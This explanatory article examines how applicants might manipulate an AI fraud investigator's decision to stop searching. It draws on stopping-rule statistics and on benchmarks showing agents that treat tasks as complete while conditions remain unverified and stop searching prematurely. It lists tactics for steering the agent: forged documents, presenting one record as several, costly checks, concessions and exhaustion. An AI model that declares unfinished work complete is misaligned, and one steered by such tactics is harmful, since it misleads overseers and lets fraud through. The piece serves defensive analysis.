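# Can strategic applicants game an AI investigator's decision about when to stop searching?

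## How does an AI investigator decide that it has seen enough?

An AI investigator is an AI system that gathers and weighs evidence about an applicant (someone who wants a refund, benefit, loan, grant or licence) and then either decides the case or hands it to a person. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is piloting one. The IRS already uses machine-learning models to search tax returns for anomalies, and it compares the returns they flag with other data to see whether the risk of fraud or identity theft is high. Employees now read the extensive correspondence that follows themselves. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Jim Clifford, the IRS official in charge of return integrity, wants an AI agent to read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case, and hand the case to an employee "at the point where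 it's really ready to make a decision".

Clifford said that judgments will stay with people, and he gave no date for deployment. But the agent still decides when a case is ready to pass on. If it does so after receiving a reply and one attachment, the employee has only those to judge. The employee can ask for more, but only after noticing that something is missing.

In statistics, a stopping rule determines, after each piece of evidence, whether to keep searching or decide now. A dishonest applicant benefits if the search ends before the investigator finds a damaging fact. Because applicants supply some of the evidence, they may be able to game the rule by changing what the investigator observes without changing the underlying facts. This section first explains how stopping rules work when nobody interferes with the evidence.

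### Selecting cases and investigating them

Much of the AI that agencies describe as fighting fraud only selects cases for people to investigate. A model scores a large pool of claims, and staff look into those with high scores. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays out benefits, works this way. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of its system, describes a classifier that scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, before the department pays. The model dates from 2021 and was still in use and in dispute when Trendall (2026) examined it in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The direct savings have been small. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff reviewed and rejected.

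The Department for Work and Pensions is developing more selection models. In October 2025 the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one machine-learning model in deployment at the department and four in development or testing. In October 2026 Lilian Greenwood wrote for the department in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. By November 2026 the department was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a review checks whether a claim is accurate, and a fraud investigation is a further step.

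The IRS agent, by contrast, would work on a case that somebody or something has already selected, and would read what the applicant sends. The IRS has reasons to want such help. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reported that the agency cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 and that over 4,000 hires since have left the headcount mostly unchanged. The agency also has hundreds of other uses for AI, and Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported that it had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

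An investigating agent must repeatedly decide whether to request another piece of information, whereas a selection model usually just scores the data it has.

### Wald's sequential test

The classic stopping rule came out of a wartime problem about ammunition. To compare two projectile designs, the US Navy's standard method was to fix the number of test firings in advance, say 1,000, and count the wins at the end. Coleman and Sargent recount in *A Problem that stumped Milton Friedman* that a Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer long before the last round, so the remaining firings were wasted. The economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not turn the objection into a method, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed one.

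Wald's method is a sequential test, which takes evidence one item at a time and stops when the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold. It weighs each result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the applicant is honest divided by its probability if the applicant is fraudulent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check comes back clean for 90% of honest applicants and 50% of fraudulent ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and an adverse result has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The investigator starts at 1 and multiplies by the matching ratio after every check, so one adverse result cancels nearly three clean ones.

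The investigator also needs two thresholds, for example approving when the running product reaches 10 and refusing when it falls to 1/10. Four clean results in a row are then enough for approval, since 1.8⁴ is about 10.5, and two adverse results in a row are enough for refusal. An applicant whose first check is adverse can still be approved, but only with seven clean results after it.

A threshold of 10 keeps each error rate to at most 10%. The investigator approves an applicant only when the run of results is at least ten times as probable for an honest applicant as for a fraudulent one. Adding up the probabilities of all such runs shows that a fraudulent applicant's chance of approval is at most a tenth of an honest applicant's, and so at most 10%. By the same argument, at most 10% of honest applicants are wrongly refused. An agency that wants a rate of 1% sets the threshold at 100 and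 needs more checks.

These rates hold whatever the share of fraud among applicants, so an agency can use them without knowing that share. But the agency probably wants to know how many of the *approved* applicants are fraudulent, which is a slightly different question. A 10% cap on the fraudulent applicants who slip through is little help in answering it, because the answer also depends on how many fraudulent people applied.

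### The value of one more check

Under the other stopping rule, the investigator runs another check only if that check is expected to save more money than it costs. The expected saving is called the value of information, and it equals the expected reduction in decision losses before subtracting the cost of the check.

To apply it to the running example, suppose that 20% of applicants are fraudulent. Suppose also that a false approval (approving an applicant who should have been refused) carries a loss of 100, a wrong refusal a loss of 20, and each check a loss of 1. An investigator that must decide immediately should then approve whenever the probability of fraud is below one in six, the point at which both decisions have the same expected loss.

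Suppose an investigator has 100 applicants, 80 honest and 20 fraudulent. Each fraudulent applicant it approves loses 100, and each honest applicant it refuses loses 20. With no evidence, approving everyone loses 20 × 100 = 2,000 and refusing everyone loses 80 × 20 = 1,600, so the investigator would refuse everyone. If it runs one check on each applicant, 72 honest and 10 fraudulent applicants get clean results. It approves them and loses 10 × 100 = 1,000. The other 8 honest and 10 fraudulent applicants get adverse results. It refuses them and loses 8 × 20 = 160. The total loss falls from 1,600 to 1,160, which saves 440, or 4.4 per applicant, and each check costs only 1.

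The calculation then repeats with the new probability of fraud. For an applicant whose results keep coming back clean, it runs as follows.

| Clean results so far | Probability of fraud | Probability of fraud if the next result is adverse | Value of the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 55.6% | 4.40 |
| 1 | 12.2% | 41.0% | 4.34 |
| 2 | 7.2% | 27.8% | 1.72 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 17.7% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 10.6% | 0 |
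| 5 | 1.3% | 6.2% | 0 |

After three clean results, a fourth check is worth only 0.14, much less than its cost of 1, so an investigator that looks one check ahead stops and approves. The third column shows why the value falls. A check can save money only if some result would change the decision. After three clean results, an adverse fourth would raise the probability of fraud to 17.7%, just above the one-in-six threshold, so the investigator would be almost indifferent about whether to approve. After four clean results, it would approve even if the fifth were adverse, so a fifth check is worth nothing.

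An investigator following this rule also refuses an applicant at the first adverse result, because no single further check could then change its decision to approval. Out of 1,000 applicants, it approves 583 of the 800 honest ones and 25 of the 200 fraudulent ones. Those 25 passed three checks by luck, not by gaming the investigator, and at the agency's own prices another check to catch them was not worth the cost.

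### Looking further ahead

Looking only one check ahead is a shortcut that ignores the value of later checks. The 0.14 rests on the assumption that the investigator must decide immediately after the fourth result. But the investigator could respond to an adverse fourth result by checking again, and further checks are very valuable when the probability of fraud is near one in six.

Coleman and Sargent set out the full calculation, in which the investigator weighs every possible continuation. Write $p$ for the probability of fraud and $J(p)$ for the lowest expected total cost from that point on. In the running example

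$J(p) = \min\{\,100p,\; 20(1-p),\; 1 + E[J(p')]\,\}$

where the three terms are the costs of approving now, refusing now, and paying for a check and then carrying on optimally from the updated probability $p'$. The solution again consists of two thresholds with a region of further search between them, as Coleman and Sargent show, so the economic route leads back to a test of Wald's form. Only the source of the thresholds differs, since they now come from losses and a starting probability where Wald's original version took them from error rates.

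Solving the equation numerically for the running example gives an approval threshold at a fraud probability of about 3.8% and a refusal threshold at about 67%. After three clean results the probability is 4.1%, slightly too high to approve, so an investigator using the full calculation runs a fourth check. That investigator also runs another check if the first result is adverse, whereas one using the shortcut, which looks less far ahead, refuses at once. The expected total cost per applicant, including checks, is about 8.1 with the full calculation and about 9.4 with the shortcut. The difference is modest, and the shortcut is much easier to compute when there are many kinds of check, which is a fair reason to use it.

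An agency that distrusts the loss figures might instead require the probability of fraud to be at most 2% before approval. In the running example, that takes five clean results in a row, since four leave the probability at 2.3%. Only 3% of fraudulent applicants get five clean results in a row, compared with 12.5% who get three. But only 59% of honest applicants get five in a row, and the rest face more checks or a refusal. Under the losses assumed here, the extra checks add more loss than they prevent. Whether the 2% rule is a mistake therefore depends on whether the assumed loss of 100 for a false approval is credible.

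### What the numbers take for granted

All of these calculations treat the checks as independent, meaning that if we already know whether the applicant is honest, one result doesn't help predict the next. Checks on real files are rarely independent. A payslip, an employer's letter and an entry in a payroll database may all come from the same payroll record. If three clean results all rest on one record, the second and third add no information. The true probability of fraud is then 12.2%, but the investigator calculates 4.1% and stops two checks too early, confident that it has seen enough.

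The starting probability matters as much, and it depends on the AI that selects cases. The National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims in the department's targeted reviews in 2024–25 were incorrect. That figure includes honest mistakes, so it isn't a fraud rate, but it shows that a reviewed pool can contain many incorrect claims. Suppose instead that only 2% of applicants in the running example were fraudulent. An adverse first result would then raise the probability of fraud to 9%, still below one in six, and an investigator looking one check ahead would approve everyone without opening a file. A poor selection model can therefore cause a sound stopping rule to end the search too soon by giving it the wrong starting probability.

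### Several sources to open

So far every check has been alike, but a real investigator chooses among sources that differ in cost and in what they can reveal, so it must decide what order to check them in as well as when to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman formulated the standard version of this problem. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known cost of opening, and will keep the best prize found. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, restates Weitzman's solution. Each box has a reservation value, which is the size of a prize already in hand that would leave the searcher indifferent between stopping and paying to open the box. The searcher opens boxes from the highest reservation value down and stops once the best prize found exceeds every remaining reservation value.

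This order can put an option with a low average first, because the chance of finding something good enough to end the search matters more than the average. In Doval's example, a student is choosing between two schools, and each visit costs 0.25. One school is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, and 2.5 on average. The other is usually worth nothing and averages about 0.9, but it has a 5% chance of being worth 10. The student should visit the riskier school first because its reservation value is 5, while the safer school's is 4.

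Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking it. Doval drops that requirement and lets the student enrol at a school without visiting it. The student then stops searching in more cases, the best order of visits can change with what the first one reveals, and no fixed ranking of the schools is optimal in general. An investigator is closer to Doval's student, because it can always approve an application without opening the bank records. The analogy is loose, though, because the prizes in the boxes are independent, while an investigator's sources all bear on one hidden fact. What it finds in one source therefore changes the value of checking the others.

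In the running example, the investigator might also have a stronger check, say of bank records, that costs 3 and comes back clean for 95% of honest applicants but only 10% of fraudulent ones. This check is worth 13.2 at the outset, so it is clearly the one to run first. But if the investigator started with the three cheap checks and all came back clean, the bank records would then be worth only 2.7, which is less than they cost. It would approve the applicant without opening them, even though they are the only source that exposes 90% of fraudulent applicants.

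Language-model agents usually apply neither formula. Such an agent reads the current file, judges whether the evidence suffices, and then either requests another document or writes its conclusion. Typically nobody has given it a fraud rate or a figure for the loss from a false approval, and it keeps no running likelihood ratio. Clifford's description of the IRS pilot, as Bracken reports it, contains no formula for deciding when to stop either. Developers can add one by having the model estimate the probabilities and using ordinary code to compare them with a threshold, but the estimates would still come from the model's reading of a file that the applicant partly wrote.

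## What can an applicant change to make the search stop early?

A stopping rule depends on the results so far, how independent they are, what another check would cost, what it might reveal, and which offence the investigator suspects. An applicant has some influence over all of these factors. The table below uses the running example, in which 20% of applicants are fraudulent and an investigator who looks one check ahead approves after three clean results. Without gaming, 12.5% of fraudulent applicants pass all three checks. The other percentages depend on how much the applicant can change each factor and, like the rest of the example, are invented.

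| What the applicant changes | How | Fraudulent applicants approved | What an honest applicant might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results | Forges documents | 61% | Recreates a lost receipt |
| Their apparent independence | Presents one record as three | 50% | Sends a payslip and an employer's letter based on the same payroll |
| The cost of a further check | Makes later records bulky, slow or scattered | 25% | Has accounts at several banks |
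| The expected yield of a further check | Explains a bad result before it arrives | 50% | Gives the true reason for a gap |
| The suspected offence | Concedes a small fault | 100% | Admits a real mistake |

### Forging the results

Forging means producing false evidence that looks real. Suppose forged documents raise the share of clean results among fraudulent applicants from 50% to 85%, close to the 90% for honest ones. A fraudulent applicant's chance of passing three checks then rises from 12.5% to 0.85³, or 61%. Out of 1,000 applicants, the investigator still approves 583 honest ones, but it now approves 123 fraudulent ones instead of 25.

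The investigator has no information about this and still calculates with the old 50%. After three clean results it estimates the probability of fraud at 4.1%, when it is really 17.4%. That is just above one in six, the threshold at which refusing becomes the better decision. The expected total cost per applicant, including checks, rises from 9.4 to 19.3, which is more than the 16 it would cost the agency to refuse everyone without opening a file.

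If the investigator finds out how common forging is, it will give a clean result a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. One clean result then lowers the probability of fraud from 20% to just 19.1%. The investigator would refuse the applicant whether the first check came back clean or adverse, so that check is worthless on its own. More checks don't help, because a check is most valuable when the probability of fraud is one in six, and even there it saves only 0.83 and costs 1. The investigator therefore refuses everyone without checking, including the 80% who are honest.

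But if the investigator refuses everyone, forged documents gain their owners nothing, so fraudulent applicants who have to pay for them or risk prosecution will stop forging. The checks then become informative again, the first one is again worth 4.4, and the investigator should go back to checking, which makes forging worthwhile again. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, so any equilibrium here must involve some forging, but not universal forging.

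This argument assumes that forging documents is expensive or risky. If it were neither, fraudulent applicants would have no reason to stop, and the investigator could go on refusing everyone, including honest applicants, indefinitely.

### Has AI made forging cheaper?

False papers were cheap before AI. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from the US Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG) describes a man who assumed another person's identity around 1995 and later applied for Medicare and retirement benefits in that name. He admitted buying a birth certificate in the victim's name for $50 from someone he met in an Iowa bar. A court ordered him to repay about $61,000. When a document costs so little, AI's effect on its price probably matters less than the skill and time AI saves and how easily a forger can now make several documents agree.

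The trade press reports a quick change in how people fake documents. According to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026), AI has become the most common way to fake an expense receipt, whereas people used to rely on templates from specialised websites. That could happen without any rise in the total number of fake receipts. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that insurers think doctored photos and invented paperwork have become very easy to make and that their defences have fallen behind. This is the industry's impression rather than a measurement.

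The SSA inspector general's office has warned about AI for several years. In July 2023 it announced a task force on AI fraud, after one of its agents had briefed a congressional subcommittee (SSA OIG, 2023). In June 2026 Michelle Anderson, who leads the office's audits, told Congress that criminals can use AI to generate fraudulent identity documents and to invent synthetic identities for benefit applications. Her testimony describes possible uses of AI and gives no count of cases (Anderson, 2026, *Written Testimony*). In September Chad Bungard, the office's chief strategy officer, said that criminals are looking to AI to commit fraud (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). These warnings are informed, but they don't establish how many forged applications the agency receives.

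A contract dispute decided in August 2026 comes closer to a documented case. Venergy, a construction management company, claimed about $4.23 million from the US Department of Veterans Affairs over a delayed contract. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals found that somebody had manipulated and redacted the financial statements Venergy handed over. The board concluded that if the department had missed this, it would have had to defend against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million. The board dismissed the claim as a sanction.

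The board found manipulation, but AI's involvement is only suspected, on much weaker evidence. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026), Venergy's chief executive testified that he had not altered the records. He said a former employee who favoured Grok, an AI tool, would have had access to his Adobe Acrobat account, but he did not know whether this person had changed anything. The company had not asked the former employee. The department alleged that somebody had hidden whole schedules of contracts behind electronic white boxes, which does not require AI.

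The department caught the changes because its damages expert could not reconcile the statements with information the department already held. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted in Washington Technology, thinks that detecting AI fraud depends on whistleblowers or on something so bad that a person notices it. This case suggests that investigators can also compare the applicant's documents with records the applicant did not supply for the purpose, a check that better image generation does not defeat.

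### Presenting one source as several

An applicant can also make evidence look stronger than it is without forging any of it, for example by sending three documents that all come from one payroll record. If the investigator counts them as independent results, a fraudulent applicant needs only one lucky result instead of three, and half of fraudulent applicants get it.

Forgery makes this worse. When the other two documents copy their contents from the underlying record, the applicant has to forge only that record, so at the 85% success rate the chance of approval is 85%. It would be 61% if the applicant had to forge three unrelated documents that were each checked separately.

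Referees may know only what the applicant told them. Agreement among such sources is a false consensus, and researchers test whether AI agents are misled by it. An investigator can guard against this by asking where the information in each document came from, but often only the applicant can answer.

### Making the next check expensive or pointless

In the running example, the third check is worth 1.72 to an investigator that has seen two clean results, and it costs 1. If the applicant can raise that cost to 2, the investigator stops after two clean results and approves, which doubles a fraudulent applicant's chance of approval to 25%.

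If every check cost more than 4.4, the investigator would not run even the first one, and with 20% of applicants fraudulent, it would refuse the application. Raising the cost helps the applicant only once the file already favours approval, so a strategic applicant would keep the early checks easy and make the later ones hard.

Costs also affect which evidence the investigator looks at. The bank records described earlier cost 3 to check and come back clean for only 10% of fraudulent applicants. They are worth 13.2 before costs at the start, so an investigator that picks the check with the highest value after costs opens them first. If the applicant's money is scattered over so many accounts that checking the records costs 10, their value after costs falls to 3.2, slightly below the cheap check's 3.4. The investigator then starts with the cheap check. After three clean cheap checks, the bank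 records are worth only 2.7, less than the cost of checking them, so the investigator never opens them.

By itself, this raises the fraudulent applicant's chance of approval only from 10% to 12.5%. But if the applicant can also forge the cheap documents, though not the bank's own records, the chance rises from 10% to 61%. A high cost mainly helps by steering the investigator away from evidence that the applicant doesn't control.

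AI should make some of these tactics less effective. A language model can read a thousand pages for far less money than a caseworker, so submitting many documents is probably a poor defence against it. But AI doesn't help when records are slow to arrive, because it can't make a foreign bank reply sooner.

An applicant can also reduce what the investigator expects to learn from a search without changing its cost. Suppose an applicant with one clean result says the payroll database is unreliable because the employer has just changed its payroll provider. An investigator that believes this might expect an adverse result from 40% of honest applicants in that position, instead of 10%. An adverse result would then raise the probability of fraud only from 12.2% to 14.8%, still below one in six. No result could change the decision, so the investigator approves without checking the database, and half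 of the fraudulent applicants get through.

The explanation may well be true, and an investigator that ignored all explanations would wrongly refuse many honest people. It would be better to check the explanation, for example by asking the payroll provider when it took over.

Expectations also matter when an AI investigator hands the case to a person, because people often miss things they rarely see. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* recounts Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's finding that detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. An employee who receives a long run of files without problems from the AI may similarly miss a bad one.

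### Conceding a small fault

An applicant under suspicion can admit to a small fault in the hope that the investigator stops searching before finding a larger one. For example, someone who has invented a business expense might admit to claiming the wrong travel allowance, apologise and offer to repay it. This only makes sense if the penalty for the small fault is much lighter than for the large one.

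The concession works by explaining why the case looked suspicious. Suppose 2% of applicants are fraudulent, and a flag from the selection model raised the probability to 20% for this one. If the investigator decides that the travel mistake caused the flag, the probability returns to 2%, and an investigator looking one check ahead approves without running any checks. This reasoning is sound if honest applicants make such mistakes at least as often as fraudulent ones. But if fraudulent applicants plant them on purpose, the mistake is itself a reason for some suspicion.

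In a related error that radiologists call "satisfaction of search", a reader who has found one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman whose mammogram showed a mass in the right breast. A later CT scan revealed a tumour in the left breast too, and when doctors rechecked the mammogram, they found a sign of it that they had overlooked.

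The term "satisfaction of search" comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists feel satisfied after finding one abnormality and stop looking too soon. Nobody tested this for about 30 years, according to a 2021 review by Stephen Adamo and colleagues, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. When researchers did test it, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. Other explanations then gained support. Finding one abnormality might make radiologists more likely to notice similar ones, or thinking about it might leave less attention for finding others.

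Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, revived the original theory. They hid faint faces, some easy to spot and some hard, in photographs of forests and asked people to find them all at an average of 30 seconds per picture. Each hard face appeared alone for some participants and beside an easy one for others, with nothing else changed. Sixty people without medical training found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of those beside an easy face. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% and 50.0%, respectively.

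The untrained participants also gave up sooner after a first find. They searched for 12.8 seconds when they found an easy face and missed the hard one, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a picture's only face. Those who kept looking longest after a first find detected more of the hard faces. Hollingworth and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have missed the drop in search time because many measured total viewing time, which includes the time spent on the first find. However, their radiologist sample was less than half the size they needed for a reliable test, and they accept that other causes may contribute.

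The explanations based on eyesight and attention apply poorly to an AI investigator, since a language model doesn't scan a file as a person scans an image. The explanation based on stopping early applies better because it concerns the task. A reader who only has to say whether an image is abnormal has finished after one find, and so has an agent instructed to find out why a tax return was flagged. The laboratory effect of about 10 to 18 percentage points arose without anybody trying to exploit it, so it is a poor guide to what an applicant could achieve with a deliberate concession.

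The mammography review recommends surveying the whole image systematically before concentrating on the main finding. An AI investigator could similarly complete a list of checks for serious fraud regardless of what the applicant admits. These checks add work when the admission is honest.

### Early approval, exhaustion and delay

Instead of seeking a quick approval, some applicants want the investigator to run out of resources. An AI agent usually has a limit on its steps, running time or spending per case, and checking harmless discrepancies can use up that limit before the agent reaches the damaging record. The applicant may well succeed if the agent then approves the application or passes a summary with little detail to a busy employee, but gains nothing if the agent refuses the application.

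Other applicants want the search to continue indefinitely, because a benefit claimant may keep receiving payments during a review and a licence holder may keep trading. In the running example, an investigator that uses the full calculation keeps checking while the probability of fraud is between about 3.8% and 67%, so an applicant who wants delay supplies evidence mixed enough to keep the probability in that range. Telling the investigator to search longer protects against early approval but helps this applicant. A firm deadline stops the delay, but it makes exhaustion easier if the investigator must approve when time runs out.

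### When honest applicants do the same

Honest people also do most of these things. They send overlapping documents, keep money in several accounts, explain gaps in advance and admit mistakes. In an opinion piece, *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, Hughes (2026) observes that consumers increasingly use generative AI to navigate insurance claims. A polished letter or an AI-written summary is therefore weak evidence of fraud unless fraudulent applicants send such things much more often than honest ones do.

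An agency that checks everybody in response to a suspected threat can use a lot of resources and find little. In April 2025 the SSA added an anti-fraud check to benefit claims made by phone, which held each claim for three days. The check flagged two likely frauds among more than 110,000 claims and slowed retirement claims by 25%, Government Executive (2025) reported. An agency document described the risk of fraud as "extremely low". After staff objected, the SSA stopped applying the check to disability claims but kept it for retirement and survivors' claims.

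## How easily are present AI agents led to stop too soon?

Most language-model agents have no formal stopping rule, so whether they stop at the right time depends on how well they judge if the evidence is sufficient. Researchers have tested this mainly on agents that answer questions by searching the web or Wikipedia. A quiz question is much simpler than a tax case, but in both the agent must decide after each search whether to search again or answer. In most of these tests nobody interferes with the evidence, so the results show how often agents stop too soon when no applicant is trying to make them.

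### Answers without enough evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that examines each step of a search as well as the final answer. Three experts labelled 190 runs. GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels mostly agreed with theirs, then labelled 28,493 runs. It rated search results as good if they were clear and seemed to contain the answer. All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, or versions of it with further training.

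In 63.1% of runs, the basic model answered without ever finding good evidence. Worked examples in its instructions reduced this to 51.1%. Four agents trained by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers, averaged 35.3%. When these trained agents stopped early and answered from poor evidence, they were right 8.4% of the time, compared with 31.6% when they answered from good evidence.

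An appendix instead reports that the trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. An answer ends the run, so this figure should equal the 35.3%. The lower figure is safer to use because Shao and colleagues also break it down by agent, from 22.6% to 46.1%. The agent with the 22.6% rate was the most likely to find good evidence and still give no answer, which it did in 18.7% of runs.

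Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, set a task closer to an eligibility check. They collected 215 questions whose answers must satisfy at least three separate conditions, much as a benefit claimant must live in the right area and have income and savings below set limits. A second model recorded, for each run, which conditions the search results supported and which the agent treated as met. People who checked its verdicts on whether an answer was fully verified found 93% of them accurate.

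The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, left at least one condition unverified in its answers to 52.1% of the questions, and the worst did so for 94.9%. Ko and colleagues call this "illusory completion", because the agent treats the task as finished when it isn't. Checking only the final answers would miss much of the problem, since about a third of Tongyi's correct answers also had an unverified condition. An investigator that skipped conditions in this way could build a good record by correctly approving honest applicants, and then approve a dishonest one who failed a condition it hadn't checked.

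Skipping conditions was the most common failure when gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ran a simple search loop. In 60% of runs, it finished without ever addressing at least one condition. In 56%, it got stuck on searches that brought nothing new, and in about 10%, it overlooked a result that contradicted its answer. One run can show several of these failures. Skipping helps a dishonest applicant most, because the applicant then needs no forged evidence. Compared with the smaller 20-billion-parameter version, gpt-oss-120b answered slightly more questions correctly (39.1% against 36.3%) but left conditions unverified more often (76.3% against 62.8%).

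Newer models still make similar mistakes. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating a software product's user documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it edited the first page that seemed relevant and left other affected pages out of date. The agents made these mistakes even though they had access to the whole project. Writing documentation is a different job from investigating an applicant, but an investigator that stops at the first plausible explanation makes much the same mistake.

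### What makes an agent stop

Some agents respond to cues that have little to do with the evidence. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) simulated medical consultations in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, decided after each patient reply whether to stop asking questions. Before training, it rarely stopped. After ordinary training on examples of stopping and continuing, it stopped more often as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. The paper illustrates this with only three conversations, so it may not be general. But an applicant could exploit such a tendency by sending many harmless replies.

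Agents may also stop searching when there is more to find. *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured premature stopping in eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three sets of questions. The rates ranged from 36% to 83%. These are probably too high, because the paper counted every wrong answer as a premature stop, and more searching would not have corrected every error.

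In their breakdown by difficulty, an agent made an average of 2.5 searches on questions that required two facts, and its premature-stopping rate was 39.9%. On questions that required five or more facts, it made only 2.8 searches, and the rate was 70.0%. If an agent makes about three searches whatever the case, an applicant could benefit from scattering money over many accounts even if every search were free.

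A third influence is the balance of the evidence. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer, such as how many eggs tigers lay. The models correctly declined to answer those only 16–20% of the time when everything the search returned seemed to support an answer, compared with 89–99% when everything pointed against one. Xie and colleagues grouped the questions by what the search happened to find, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, an applicant's own documents will nearly all support approval, so a file that contains little else resembles the searches that returned only support for an answer.

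GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones in the same conversation. An AI investigator that processes many honest applications in one session might also become too ready to approve the next one. An agency can avoid this by starting a new session for each applicant.

### When longer searches do harm

Agents often search too much already, which is a drawback to making them search for longer. Zhang and colleagues interrupted agents that had chosen to search, told them to answer immediately, and counted the search as unnecessary if the answer was right. The rate of unnecessary searching ranged from 2% to 44%, depending on the model and the questions. Reinforcement learning tended to reduce premature stopping but increase unnecessary searching, presumably because it rewarded correct answers and did not penalize searches.

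Unnecessary searches can also make the decision worse. Across nine models, Xie and colleagues found that access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven. It also declined fewer and fewer of the unanswerable questions, as each extra search gave it another chance to find something that looked like support.

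The formulas for the value of information assume that the investigator weighs each new result correctly. If it does, more information can waste money but can't make its decisions worse on average. But a language model may weigh results badly, and then an applicant could benefit from a longer search as well as a shorter one.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct remedy is to give the agent an explicit criterion for when it has enough evidence. Ko and colleagues gave agents a list, updated after each step, of which conditions the search results had confirmed, contradicted or left open. For comparison, they also made an agent without the list keep searching after it had tried to stop. The results for gpt-oss-120b were as follows.

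| Version of the agent | Answers with an unverified condition | Correct answers | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76.3% | 39.1% | 43.8 |
| Forced to search longer | 52.9% | 41.3% | 70.5 |
| Running list of conditions | 49.8% | 50.7% | 41.6 |

Both remedies reduced unverified answers by about the same amount. But the list did so without lengthening the search, and it produced many more correct answers. Without a list, the agent used much of its extra time to confirm answers it already had. The benefit varied between models. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the list reduced the number of steps from 48.1 to 16.9 but barely changed the share of unverified answers (52.1% to 51.4%).

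The list only informs the agent, which can still stop while conditions are unresolved. An agency could have ordinary code reject any decision until each item has a result or a recorded reason why none is available. This exhaustion check would combine the two remedies that Ko and colleagues tested separately. It would stop an agent from skipping a listed condition but wouldn't catch forgeries, because a forged payslip would satisfy the income item just as a real one would. The list must also contain the right items. If an agency left out bank records, the agent would complete every item and still miss the fraud.

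Another approach is to train the agent to recognise sufficient evidence. For CaRT, Liu and colleagues built pairs of almost identical consultations. In one, the last reply made a correct diagnosis much more likely, so the model should stop. In the other, they replaced that exchange with an uninformative one, so the model should continue. Both conversations were the same length, so the model could not use length as a cue. Training raised the share of test cases in which the model chose correctly from 56.7%, little better than chance, to 84.9%.

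Adding written reasons to the training examples made the model more consistent about when it stopped, but lowered this score to 66.3%. The method still had an advantage, though a smaller one, on skin conditions, which the training had not covered. Having a model state its confidence and stop at 80% also helped slightly. An agency could build similar pairs from closed cases by taking a file in which one record exposed the fraud and removing that record. It would have to know the truth about those cases, and it would be training the agent on frauds it had already caught.

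Zhang and colleagues trained agents on examples of both stopping too soon and searching too long. The gains were small. On one set of questions, premature stopping fell from 52.1% to 51.8% and unnecessary searching from 32.8% to 30.8%. When they used only the examples of stopping too soon, premature stopping fell further, to 44.1%, but unnecessary searching rose to 35.8%. An agency that fears false approvals more than wasted searches might prefer agents trained the second way. But the share of correct answers barely changed, from 38.1% to 38.7%, so it's unclear how much the agents' decisions improved.

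Changing the instructions takes much less effort. When Xie and colleagues told six models that declining to answer was acceptable, the average share of unanswerable questions they declined rose from 50.2% to 60.2%. Giving them examples raised it to 63.4%. Each change lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two percentage points. The equivalent for an AI investigator would be to tell it that "not enough evidence to decide" is a proper conclusion and give it somewhere to send such cases.

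### When somebody plants the evidence

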